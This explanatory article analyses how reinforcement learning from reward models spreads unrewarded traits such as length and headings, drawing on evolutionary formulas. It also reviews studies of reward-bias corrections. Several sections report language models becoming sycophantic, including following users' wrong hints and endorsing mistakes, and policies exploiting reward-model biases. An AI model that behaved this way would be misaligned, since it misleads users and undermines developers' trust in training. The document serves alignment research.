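In the example above, the predicted change in score is 0 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the score rises by 0.30, the added headings account for the whole effect of lengthening the answer. If it rises by 0.60, the regression leaves half the increase unexplained. The edit may have added correct content that the labels did not capture, or the reward may not be linear in the features. Reading the pairs whose predicted and actual changes differ most is a practical way to find out which.

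Researchers can also use edited pairs to regress the change in score on the changes in features. Both versions answer the same prompt and come from the same original, so differences between topics or writers cannot bias the coefficients. Researchers also choose which features to change, so they can make sure that length and headings often change separately. Unintended edits remain a problem if nobody measures them, so each pair should consist of a rewrite and a rewrite of that rewrite.

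## Why unrewarded behaviours still spread in training

Training can often change response length even when a developer has found, by regression or by editing, that the reward model gives length no weight. This is because training reweights whole responses, so it also favours whatever length the high-scoring responses happen to have. To predict the change in length, the developer needs the selection differential s rather than the selection gradient β.

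### How far each feature moves

In the ideal policy under a KL penalty, the multiplier exp(R/τ)/Z(x) takes the place of relative fitness and, like it, averages 1. The Robertson–Price identity therefore gives the change in the mean of any feature φ:

change in mean φ = Cov(φ, exp(R/τ)) / Z(x)

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved this for any bounded feature. When τ is large compared with the spread of the scores, exp(R/τ) is close to 1 + R/τ and, with scores measured from their mean, Z(x) is close to 1. To first order, then,

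change in mean φ ≈ Cov(φ, R)/τ = s/τ

The covariance is among the starting policy's responses to a single prompt. Averaging over prompts gives the within-prompt s.

The approximation becomes exact when the features are jointly normal and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Shapira and colleagues do not treat this case, but the derivation is short. With features z measured from their means, the starting density is proportional to exp(−½zᵀP⁻¹z). Multiplying it by exp(βᵀz/τ) and completing the square gives a constant times

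exp(−½(z − Pβ/τ)ᵀP⁻¹(z − Pβ/τ))

This is another normal distribution with the same P, and its mean has moved by Pβ/τ, which is s/τ.

In the example with length, headings and correctness, τ = 1 gives these shifts in standard deviations:

| Feature | Weight in the reward (β) | Shift in the policy (s/τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0 | 0.60 |
| Headings | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Correctness | 1.0 | 1.05 |

Length rises as much as headings do, although the reward model gives it no weight. The mean score rises by 0.5 × 0.60 + 1.0 × 1.05 = 1.35, and none of that comes from the extra length. Even if length had a weight of −0.2, s for length would be −0.20 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.40, and answers would still get longer.

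Unlike β, s does not depend on the list of features. Length's shift is 0.60 whether or not anyone has counted the headings.

Sampling several answers and keeping the best one has a similar effect without any training. If the scores are normally distributed too, the best of eight answers is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean score. Length has a 0.52 correlation with the score, so the chosen answers are 0.52 × 1.42 = 0.74 standard deviations longer than average.

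### A test on sycophancy

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the gap in mean score between responses with and without it, where p is the share of responses that have it. Suppose responses that agree with a user's mistake score 0.1 higher on average and τ = 0.5. If half of the starting policy's responses agree, the first-order rise is 0.25 × 0.1/0.5, or 5 percentage points. If only 1% agree, the rise is about 0.2 points, because training has few such responses to amplify.

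Shapira and colleagues measured this gap on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing responses had the higher mean score. They then took N answers to each prompt from a different language model and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others.

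Since a reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers, some match between the two was expected. More usefully, a gap measured on responses written to specification carried over to answers that another model wrote freely. This prediction did not depend on whether agreement itself raised the score or a correlated trait did, such as a warmer tone.

Strong optimisation can reverse the first-order prediction, because exp(R/τ) weights very high scores heavily when τ is small. Suppose half the responses correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of these score 0 while 10% score 5. Agreement has the lower mean score, 0.5, so its covariance with reward is negative. Its share falls, as predicted, from 50% to 49% at τ = 5, but rises to 56% at τ = 2 and 85% at τ = 1.

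### What offspring inherit

Biologists need one more step to predict the next generation, because animals pass on only part of what made them successful. The multivariate breeder's equation is

Δz̄ = GP⁻¹s = Gβ

where Δz̄ is the change in the trait means from one generation to the next. G is the additive genetic covariance matrix, the part of the traits' variances and covariances that comes from heritable genetic differences. As *Method of Moments Estimation of High-Dimensional Covariance Using a Parametric Model* (2026) explains, a combination of traits with little or no genetic variance will hardly evolve, however strongly selection favours it.

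Selection can thus change the animals alive today without changing their descendants. In *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020) studied 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, an Australian songbird, over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first weeks out of the nest, with a standardised gradient of 0.108. The genetic gradient was −0.025, so genes for being heavy did not seem to improve survival. Mass and survival rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that good conditions raised both. The genetic estimate is imprecise (its interval runs from −0.19 to 0.107), but earlier work had found no change in the population's mean nestling mass.

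Hajduk and colleagues point out that the breeder's equation works only if β includes every genetically correlated trait that affects fitness. Predicting the response from the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness does not require this, for the same reason that s does not depend on the feature list.

The counterpart of G for a language model is an inference from the formulas rather than a published result. In the ideal solution, training changes only how common each response is. Each response keeps all its features, so G equals P and Gβ equals s, apart from the factor 1/τ. Similarly, the offspring of asexual organisms inherit nearly the whole genome intact, and Grimmer (2026) notes in *Direct From Darwin* that the distinction between additive and total genetic variance disappears in this case. Differences between prompts are like the good season in biology, in that a covariance that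 comes only from them does not reach the trained policy.

### One network writes every response

Training cannot adjust each of a real policy's responses separately, because they all come from the same parameters. Changing those parameters to make one response more common also changes how likely others are.

A policy with a single adjustable number shows what this can do. Let p be the probability that an answer has headings, and also the probability that it is long, with the two decided independently. The reward is 1 for headings and 0 otherwise. Training raises p from 0.5 to 0.6:

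| Answer | Reward | Share before | Share after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with headings | 1 | 25% | 36% | 1.44 |
| Short, with headings | 1 | 25% | 24% | 0.96 |
| Long, no headings | 0 | 25% | 24% | 0.96 |
| Short, no headings | 0 | 25% | 16% | 0.64 |

Before training, length has no correlation with headings or with reward, so β and s are both zero for length. Yet training raises the share of long answers from 50% to 60%. Short answers with headings become slightly rarer, even though they earn the full reward. Length spreads here because one parameter controls both length and headings, much as a single gene can affect two traits.

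The general form follows from the chain rule, although none of the works discussed here write it this way. Let Jᵢ be the list of slopes of feature i's mean with respect to each of the network's parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of the mean reward is β₁J₁ + … + βₙJₙ. (The KL penalty adds nothing at the starting policy, where its slope is zero.) A small step of size η in that direction changes the mean of feature i by

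η(Jᵢ·J₁)β₁ + … + η(Jᵢ·Jₙ)βₙ

This is Gβ with Gᵢⱼ = η Jᵢ·Jⱼ. The entry for two features is large when the same parameters strongly affect both, whether or not the features occur together in the starting policy's answers. In the one-parameter example, P's entry for length and headings is zero, but G's is as large as the entry for headings alone. The resemblance to biology is close, since Grimmer describes the evolutionary equation as gradient ascent, with G determining how far a population moves in each direction.

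No one seems to have measured such a matrix for length, headings and similar features. The nearest work concerns individual tokens. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) analyses how an update on one response changes a network's predictions elsewhere. It measures this influence with the empirical neural tangent kernel, which compares how the parameters affect two outputs. Part of the kernel depends on how similar the network's internal representations of two texts are. In the two models examined, the cosine similarity between representations of different texts averaged 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 would mean that they point in the same direction. When representations are this similar, the corresponding part of an update gives its largest boost to the rewarded token, even in an unrelated context. An opening phrase rewarded on one prompt could therefore spread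 to others.

The kernel changes as the network learns, so G would change too. But *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites some evidence from earlier work that the relative influence of one example on another stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

### When the algorithm adds its own selection

The training algorithm can also favour some responses for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied training in which a coin flip decides each reward, so features covary with reward only by chance. A standard first-order formula predicts the change in the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, from the covariance between a response's log-probability and its reward relative to the other responses. With random rewards, the formula predicts no change. In the experiments,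 however, entropy fell, which Chen and colleagues attribute to clipping, a common rule that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. Features typical of the policy's most likely responses would presumably become more common too, even though the reward did not favour them.

The formula also does poorly with ordinary rewards. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared its predictions with measured step-to-step changes in entropy and found generally weak rank correlations. The suspected reason is that the formula assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses a different optimiser. So s/τ is a reasonable first estimate of the direction in which a policy will move, but it is unlikely to predict the size of the change accurately.

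### The Price equation in training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, avoid assumptions about the optimiser by starting from the change in probability itself. Let ω be a response's probability after an update divided by its probability before, which is the last column of the table above. Then

change in mean φ = Cov(ω, φ) + E(ω Δφ)

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The first term, selection, covers changes in how common each response is. The second, transmission, covers changes in the feature value of a given response. Transmission is zero for any feature of the text, such as word count, because its value is the same whichever version of the policy wrote the text. It can be non-zero for a feature of the network's internal activity, because training may change how the network represents the same text.

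Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if selection changes it even though the reward function does not explicitly target it. They first demonstrate this in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each. Every response has a hidden quality, which alone determines its chance of earning a reward, and either has or lacks a trait that correlates with quality. The policy learned over 2,000 updates with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively, though a trait that no response has cannot spread.

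This is true hitchhiking, because the researchers built the reward and know that it does not include the trait. Each response in the simulation also has its own adjustable parameter, so the situation in the one-parameter example cannot arise, and the trait's covariance with reward is a good predictor of how the trait changes.

Their example from nature is less apt. They present the widowbird's long tail as a trait that accompanies success without causing it, but Andersson's experiment, which they cite, found that lengthening the tail led to more matings, though not necessarily more surviving offspring. The silver foxes they mention at the end are a much better example. From 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

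### What agreement with the equation can show

Soubki and colleagues report that the Price equation closely tracks the changes they measured. For a feature of the text, the two must match, because Cov(ω, φ) equals E(ωφ) − E(φ), and E(ωφ) is the mean after the update. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, calls the equation a mathematical tautology, but he doesn't mean this as a criticism, because rewriting a quantity can reveal how its parts relate. The experiments instead test whether a few hundred sampled responses are enough to estimate ω and the covariance accurately, which they usually were.

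The covariance is also with ω rather than reward. The two agree in the ideal solution, where ω = exp(R/τ)/Z(x), but they can differ. In the one-parameter example, length's covariance with reward is 0 and its covariance with ω is 0.10. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) makes the same distinction. Relative fitness in the equation means the actual change in frequency, which need not match performance when something else constrains the change. A non-zero selection term therefore shows that a feature's share changed because the mix of responses changed, but not that the feature covaried with reward.

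### Learning to follow a user's hint

In their main experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on arithmetic questions with four answer options. Except in one set of runs, each prompt included a hint from a user, such as "My guess is B." The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, regardless of the hint.

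The test for sycophancy used 512 new questions, each in two versions with different wrong hints. A trained model's score was how often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint recommended another. A model that ignores hints scores 0, and one that always copies them scores 1. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. In the other runs, the score stayed near zero. Estimates from the Price equation came within 0.033 of the measured changes.

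Soubki and colleagues stress that the reward depended only on correctness. But copying the hint was a good way to be correct. The model could write at most 16 tokens, which left little room for working, and guessing among four options succeeds 25% of the time. Copying succeeds as often as the hint is right. For a model that guesses at random, the average within-prompt covariance between copying and reward is 0.25q − 0.0625, where q is the accuracy of the hints:

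| Accuracy of training hints | Covariance of copying with reward | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.04 | Hint had almost no effect |
| 25% | 0 | Hint had almost no effect |
| 50% | +0.06 | Followed almost every wrong hint |
| 75% | +0.13 | Followed almost every wrong hint |
| 90% | +0.16 | Followed almost every wrong hint |

The covariances are calculated, not measurements from the paper, but they change sign at 25%, and the behaviour appears only above that point. Copying has no direct effect on the reward once correctness is fixed, but it has a large total effect because it makes the answer more likely to be correct. Training therefore rewarded copying as a strategy, whereas the trait in the simulation could be added to any response without changing the reward.

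Copying a *wrong* hint, by contrast, always earned zero reward in training, so on prompts with wrong hints, copying had a negative covariance with reward. A policy with separate parameters for each prompt would have learned to copy on some prompts and not on others. This model used one set of parameters for all prompts and could not tell right hints from wrong ones without doing the arithmetic, so the habit it learned from right hints carried over to wrong ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the effect of shared parameters than for the effect of features that accompany reward by coincidence. Models could realistically learn to follow users' wrong suggestions in the same way, since users' suggestions are often right.

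### Features inside the network

In the last experiments, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tracked 15 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the middle of the model. They chose the features before training began. Five had the strongest positive correlations with correctness (about 0.26), five had the strongest negative ones (about −0.38), and five had correlations near zero. They scored each response on a feature by the feature's highest activation anywhere in the response.

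In one version of the experiment, training changed only the layers above the one where the features were read. A given text therefore kept exactly the same feature values, so transmission was zero. Over 20 updates, features generally rose if their initial correlation was positive and fell if it was negative. For the ten features with clear correlations, the Price estimates of the changes correlated at 0.98 with separate measurements, with a slope of 1.02. These figures support the sampling method, but they are little evidence that it can forecast changes, because the estimate requires the policy from after the update.

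The researchers did not work out what the features represent. A feature that is active when the model sets out its calculations clearly might well help it reach the right answer, but it would still count as a hitchhiker under their definition because the reward depends only on the final number. Showing that such a feature does not increase the reward would take an intervention, such as suppressing it and seeing whether the model still gets as many problems right.

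In the other version, they trained every layer, and transmission became important. Its average size was 55% of the average observed change among features with positive correlations and 2% among those with negative correlations. The average activation of one feature with a correlation of 0.26 fell during the first three updates. In fresh samples from one of the runs, selection was +0.10 and transmission was −0.14. Responses that activated the feature became more common, as its correlation with reward would suggest, but the same responses now activated it less. Someone looking only at the average would have wrongly concluded that training selected against the feature.

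One of the five features chosen for having almost no correlation with reward also changed. Selection lowered it by 0.14 in one run, but only by 0.01 and 0.04 in the other two. Shared parameters or correlations that appeared after the first update could explain this.

### Why the covariances drift

For the ideal policy, the rate at which a feature's mean changes as 1/τ increases is

d(mean φ)/d(1/τ) = Cov(φ, R)

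where the covariance is now among the responses of the policy reached so far. (This comes from differentiating the feature's mean under the ideal policy.) With normal features and a linear reward, the covariance never changes, and length keeps rising at the same rate. At τ = 0.1 it would be up by six standard deviations, which is far beyond anything the starting policy would normally write. Real features run out of variation long before that.

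Suppose 60% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones contain a worked example, and training changes only the share of correct answers, c. The covariance between worked examples and correctness is then 0.3c(1 − c), which falls from 0.075 when half the answers are correct to 0.027 at 90% and 0.003 at 99%. As c rises from 50%, the share of answers with a worked example rises from 45% and levels off near 60%. The covariance can also change because the reward is nonlinear, or because the policy starts writing responses in which the old correlations no longer hold.

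The GSM8K features levelled off after three to five updates, while correctness on the training problems kept improving, from 16% in the first few batches to 63% in the last few. So the features had stopped covarying with whatever training was still changing. One possible reason is that the early updates taught the model to stop after answering the problem. The prompt contained four solved problems, and a base model may finish the fifth and then invent a sixth. The grader reads the last answer in the text, so running on would lose the reward. Once nearly every response stopped in time, features associated with running on would have varied little. Soubki and colleagues do not offer this explanation, but reading a sample of responses from each stage would test it.

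The Price equation alone cannot predict this drift. It gives the change over one update, and the next update needs a new ω and a new covariance. Soubki and colleagues describe it as an accounting method and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the policy evolves. *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection* makes the corresponding point for biology and notes that prediction becomes possible in some models when the initial distribution is known.

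A developer can forecast the level of any feature under the ideal policy, at any value of τ, without training anything. They sample responses from the starting policy, score them, and average the feature with weights proportional to exp(R/τ). But a few high-scoring responses dominate the average as τ falls. If the scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1.35, as in the three-feature example, 1,000 weighted responses carry about as much information as 260 ordinary ones at τ = 1, and only four or five at τ = 0.5. The forecast also leaves out the effects of shared parameters and clipping. It is still good enough to pick out features worth watching, which the developer can then measure on the policy's own responses at intervals during training, as Soubki and colleagues recommend.

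## What happens when a bias is penalised or removed

A developer who notices answers getting longer in training may decide to penalise length. In the three-feature example, where the reward model gives length no weight, this stops the growth but also reduces the gain in correctness. Length's covariance with the score is 0.60, so subtracting 0.6 × length from every score brings the covariance to zero, and length no longer rises under the ideal policy. But correct answers tend to be longer, so the penalty lowers their scores too. At τ = 1, the rise in correctness shrinks from 1.05 standard deviations to 1.05 − 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.87.

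Suppose the developer cares only about correctness and discovers, by regression or editing, that the reward model directly rewards headings. Removing the reward for headings leaves a reward of 1.0 × correctness. Correctness then rises by 1.00, and length rises by 0.30 because correct answers are still longer on average.

| Reward | Length | Headings | Correctness | Correctness at equal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
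| Original | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| With a length penalty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| Without payment for headings | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

Both corrections seem to do harm at τ = 1, but they also reduce the variance of the scores, so the same τ keeps the policy closer to where it started. With normal features and a linear reward, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting policy is Var(R)/(2τ²). The last column gives results after rescaling the corrected scores to the original variance of 1.35, so that all three policies move equally far. In this fairer comparison, removing the reward for headings helps and penalising length does slight harm. The length penalty could still be worthwhile if readers dislike long answers in themselves, but it is a poor way to get correct answers.

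### What each correction removes

The length penalty removes a raw covariance, whatever its source, whereas eliminating the reward for headings removes a direct effect. Published corrections also differ in which of these they remove.

Length penalties usually subtract a fixed amount from the score for each token. A developer who increases that amount until answers stop growing has removed the covariance between length and the score. ODIN, a 2024 method, gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and then discards the length output. Zeyu Huang and colleagues published a calibration method in 2025 that needs no retraining. It fits a smooth curve that predicts the score from length, then subtracts the prediction from each score.

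These methods treat everything that length predicts as bias, including correct content that takes more words to write. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which balancing the training data by length and using two outputs each weakened the correlation with length. Each also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the error rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

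Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the weights w in the reward model's last step, R = w · h + b. They train a sparse autoencoder so that one of its features, z, tracks a property such as length. They then compute C, the list of covariances between z and each number in h. The edited weights are

w′ = w − λ [(w · C)/(C · C)] C

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since the score is linear in h, w · C is the covariance of the score with z, and the edit multiplies it by 1 − λ. At λ = 1, it therefore removes the raw covariance in the data used to compute C.

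This also changes the weights on other features. If h contained only length, headings and correctness, C would be (1, 0.6, 0.3), and a full-strength edit for length would change the weights from (0, 0.5, 1.0) to (−0.41, 0.25, 0.88). Correctness would rise by 0.78 at τ = 1, or 1.08 at equal KL. That is slightly better than no correction, but only because the edit happens to halve the weight on headings. Liu and colleagues limit the damage by choosing λ so that accuracy on held-out comparisons drops by at most a fixed amount.

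Training on counterfactual pairs comes closer to removing a direct effect. If two answers differ only in length and are labelled a tie, the reward model learns to ignore length but not correctness. The 2025 method Crome uses tied pairs for features that should not matter and pairs with a clear winner for features that should. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on counterfactual pairs, the models' average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

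Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, use matched pairs to remove a bias without retraining the reward model. They take a concise and a verbose version of each correct answer, average the model's internal activity over each group, and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction associated with verbosity, which they remove from h before the model computes its score. Both versions are correct, so the direction should contain little information about correctness, but it will contain anything else that the rewriting changes.

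Suppose lengthening an answer by one unit also adds 0.6 units of headings. Removing the resulting direction changes the weights in the example to (−0.22, 0.37, 1.0). Correctness keeps its full weight and rises by 0.97 at τ = 1, or 1.11 at equal KL, but length still rises by 0.30. Lengthening an answer in this way has zero total effect on the edited reward, but length still covaries with the score.

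On a benchmark of varied prompts, removing the verbosity direction lowered the rank correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in an older reward model, but raised it from 0.27 to 0.31 in a newer Skywork model. The Skywork model had a different problem, so a developer who looked only at the raw correlation would wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

### Reward models that now penalise length

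Fein and colleagues gave five reward models pairs of answers to school maths questions. The incorrect answers averaged 184 words, and the correct ones averaged either 171 or 477. A reward model that judges correctness should pick the correct answer equally often at both lengths. The older model, based on DeBERTa, did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones did worse, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. Removing the verbosity direction narrowed the accuracy gap between the two lengths in both the older and newer models. A length penalty would have widened it in the newer ones.

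Correcting for confidence was riskier. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether reward models preferred high confidence on the questions they could judge correctly. In one Skywork model, removing the directions associated with confidence raised the rank correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, the same change lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, presumably because the model's response to confidence contained useful information. Removing only half of each direction left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

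On questions they could judge correctly without help, the reward models preferred to agree with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues found no linear correction that reduced this sycophancy without a harmful side effect, such as less agreement with users who were right. A network may well use much the same internal signal for both kinds of agreement, in which case removing the signal affects both.

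The corrections that did work had little effect on general accuracy. The length correction lowered the average on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the formal test for "no worse" allowed a drop of five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

### Better benchmark scores and shorter answers

Liu and colleagues report larger gains. Their method decides which features to correct in a new dataset by ranking them on two things: how strongly the score covaries with each feature, and how much the corresponding edit would change the scores. It does not need to know which responses people preferred. These are the average gains in accuracy over five reward models:

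| Benchmark | Several edits combined | Fine-tuning on controlled rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | +8.3 points | +2.0 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | +18.0 points | +4.2 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | +6.9 points | +3.5 points |

Arena-StyleConflict tests cases where style conflicts with the human choice. The 18-point gain took the reward models from 32.8% to 50.8% correct on these cases, which is only about what guessing would give. The edits removed a misleading preference but did not make the models good at these comparisons. Because the test contains only such conflicts, it also cannot measure whether the edits reduce accuracy on ordinary comparisons, where the better-presented answer is often better in other ways too.

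The results from training policies are more convincing. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words at the start, 331 after training with the original reward model and 285 after training with the edited one. A language-model judge rated the answers from the edited version higher in quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and less sycophantic. With Llama-3.2-3B, quality was the same for both reward models, and the edited one again led to shorter and less sycophantic answers. However, an overall quality rating can miss a loss of factual accuracy, which Lamparth and colleagues found when they penalised length.

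### Reward bias substitution

Their name for the general problem is reward bias substitution. A correction for one bias shifts the policy towards exploiting another, so the developer may only have swapped them. To define it, they assume a true reward, which is what the developer actually wants. A feature is spurious if the true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed. They then compare the ideal policy under the original reward model with the ideal policy under the corrected one:

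| Average true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer used to estimate the correction, a case called audit-distribution sensitivity. Lamparth and colleagues simulated this with a curved reward, using the same reward model and starting policy for two sets of audit responses. When the audit responses had a mean length of 0, the estimated weight on length was 1.0, and subtracting it lowered the average true reward by 0.10. When the mean length was −1.5, the estimate was −1.4, and subtracting it raised the average true reward by 0.14.

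The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it counts a change in either direction. In the example at the start of this section, the length penalty reduces the rise in headings from 0.60 to 0.24. If only correctness matters, this counts as harmful bias substitution, although the policy exploits headings less than before.

With normal features and a linear reward, subtracting k × length from the score changes the mean of any other feature by

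−k × (its covariance with length)/τ

A length penalty therefore increases only the features that are more common in short answers. Confidence is plausibly one, since hedging takes words, and sycophancy may be another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. But when the models gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, siding with the person was not reliably associated with length, so the link depends on how one measures sycophancy.

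The classification also depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, removing the reward for headings lowers correctness from 1.05 to 1.00 at a fixed τ, so the correction counts as harmful substitution. At equal KL, correctness rises to 1.16, and the same correction counts as a contaminated success. Lamparth and colleagues recognise this dependence and recommend a version of the correction that keeps the spread of the scores constant.

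### Why benchmark scores cannot separate these outcomes

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a set can always distinguish success from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the set includes the true reward of every response in it.

The proof is a construction with four starting policies. A reward model gives a weight of 1 to each of three features, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. Only correctness matters, and the correction removes the weight on length. The benchmark responses are the same in all four cases, so every benchmark score is the same too. The starting policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features in their answers. By the shift formula from the previous section, with τ = 1, the correction has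 these effects:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Removing the reward for length makes the trained policy more accurate if the starting policy's long answers tend to be wrong, and less accurate if they tend to be right. A benchmark of other models' answers contains no information about which is true of the starting policy.

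The theorem depends on the benchmark responses not coming from the starting policy, as Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge. If they are samples from that policy and τ is known, a developer can estimate all the changes in the table with the reweighting forecast from the previous section, subject to the same limits. The theorem therefore rules out certifying a correction with the usual kind of benchmark, but it does not show that a developer must train a policy to learn anything about the correction.

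Benchmarks that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Training depends on scale as well as rankings, so a correction that shrinks the scores can make the policy change less, which may help or hurt, without affecting the reward model's benchmark accuracy.

Benchmark accuracy still has some predictive value. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results. Accuracy is reasonable for discarding bad reward models, but it is a weak basis for claiming that a particular bias is gone.

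### What evidence is enough

A second theorem gives a simple rule that always identifies the outcome from the average true reward and the average of every spurious feature under the trained policies before and after the correction. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since these averages define the outcomes. The rule also applies to DPO because it needs only those two policies.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short training run, with at least two different starting policies. They also recommend that the developer report changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

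They also suggest trying the correction at partial strength. If a weaker version improves on the original reward model, the full correction was too strong, but if none does, the correction probably removed something useful. In the three-feature example, every length penalty lowers correctness at a fixed τ, by 0.3 for each unit of penalty. At equal KL, a small penalty of 0.25 raises correctness slightly, from 1.05 to 1.07, but larger penalties lower it. The developer would therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether the scores had been rescaled.

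The check covers only the features that someone thought to list, so a policy could start exploiting an unlisted one. It also uses averages, so it would miss a correction that made half the answers more confident and the other half less confident by the same amount. For essays or advice, nobody has the true reward, so the developer must rely on a human or model judge that may share the reward model's biases.

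### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps, using a Skywork reward model and a τ of 0.02. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per hundred tokens from each score, with four runs at each setting. They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and also required each policy to give the probability that its answer was right.

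| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| AUC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy became less accurate and slightly more confident. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether it was right. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The multiple-choice results did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

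Lamparth and colleagues describe this as pressure moving from length to confidence. Their explanation is plausible, because hedged answers tend to get lower scores from reward models and a length penalty also discourages hedging. But they did not measure whether the reward model gave higher scores to the policy's more confident answers, or whether the policy refused more questions. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 0.19, but 0.15 of that came from the fall in accuracy, which a small rise in confidence does not explain. Because one network writes every response, the penalty may have disturbed other abilities in ways that have little to do with confidence.

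The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at the larger penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52, which is wide for a test of 1,000 questions and suggests that the four runs differed a lot. The experiment covered only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

There was little length bias to correct. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, although a 256-token limit in training may have held them back. The Skywork model is one of the newer ones whose developers had already tried to remove the preference for length. The experiment is therefore best read as imposing a strong preference for short answers on a reward model that may not have needed one, much like the penalty in the three-feature example.

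### Two published corrections tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang's calibration and Fein and colleagues' verbosity direction. A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model chose the best one before and after correction. On AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration seemed to work almost perfectly. The average size of the correlation between length and score, calculated across all prompts together, dropped from 0.316 to 0.037.

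However, best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt. The table shows the correlation between length and score within prompts, and how often the corrected model's choice beat the original model's in a length-controlled comparison.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After calibration | After removing the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
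| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
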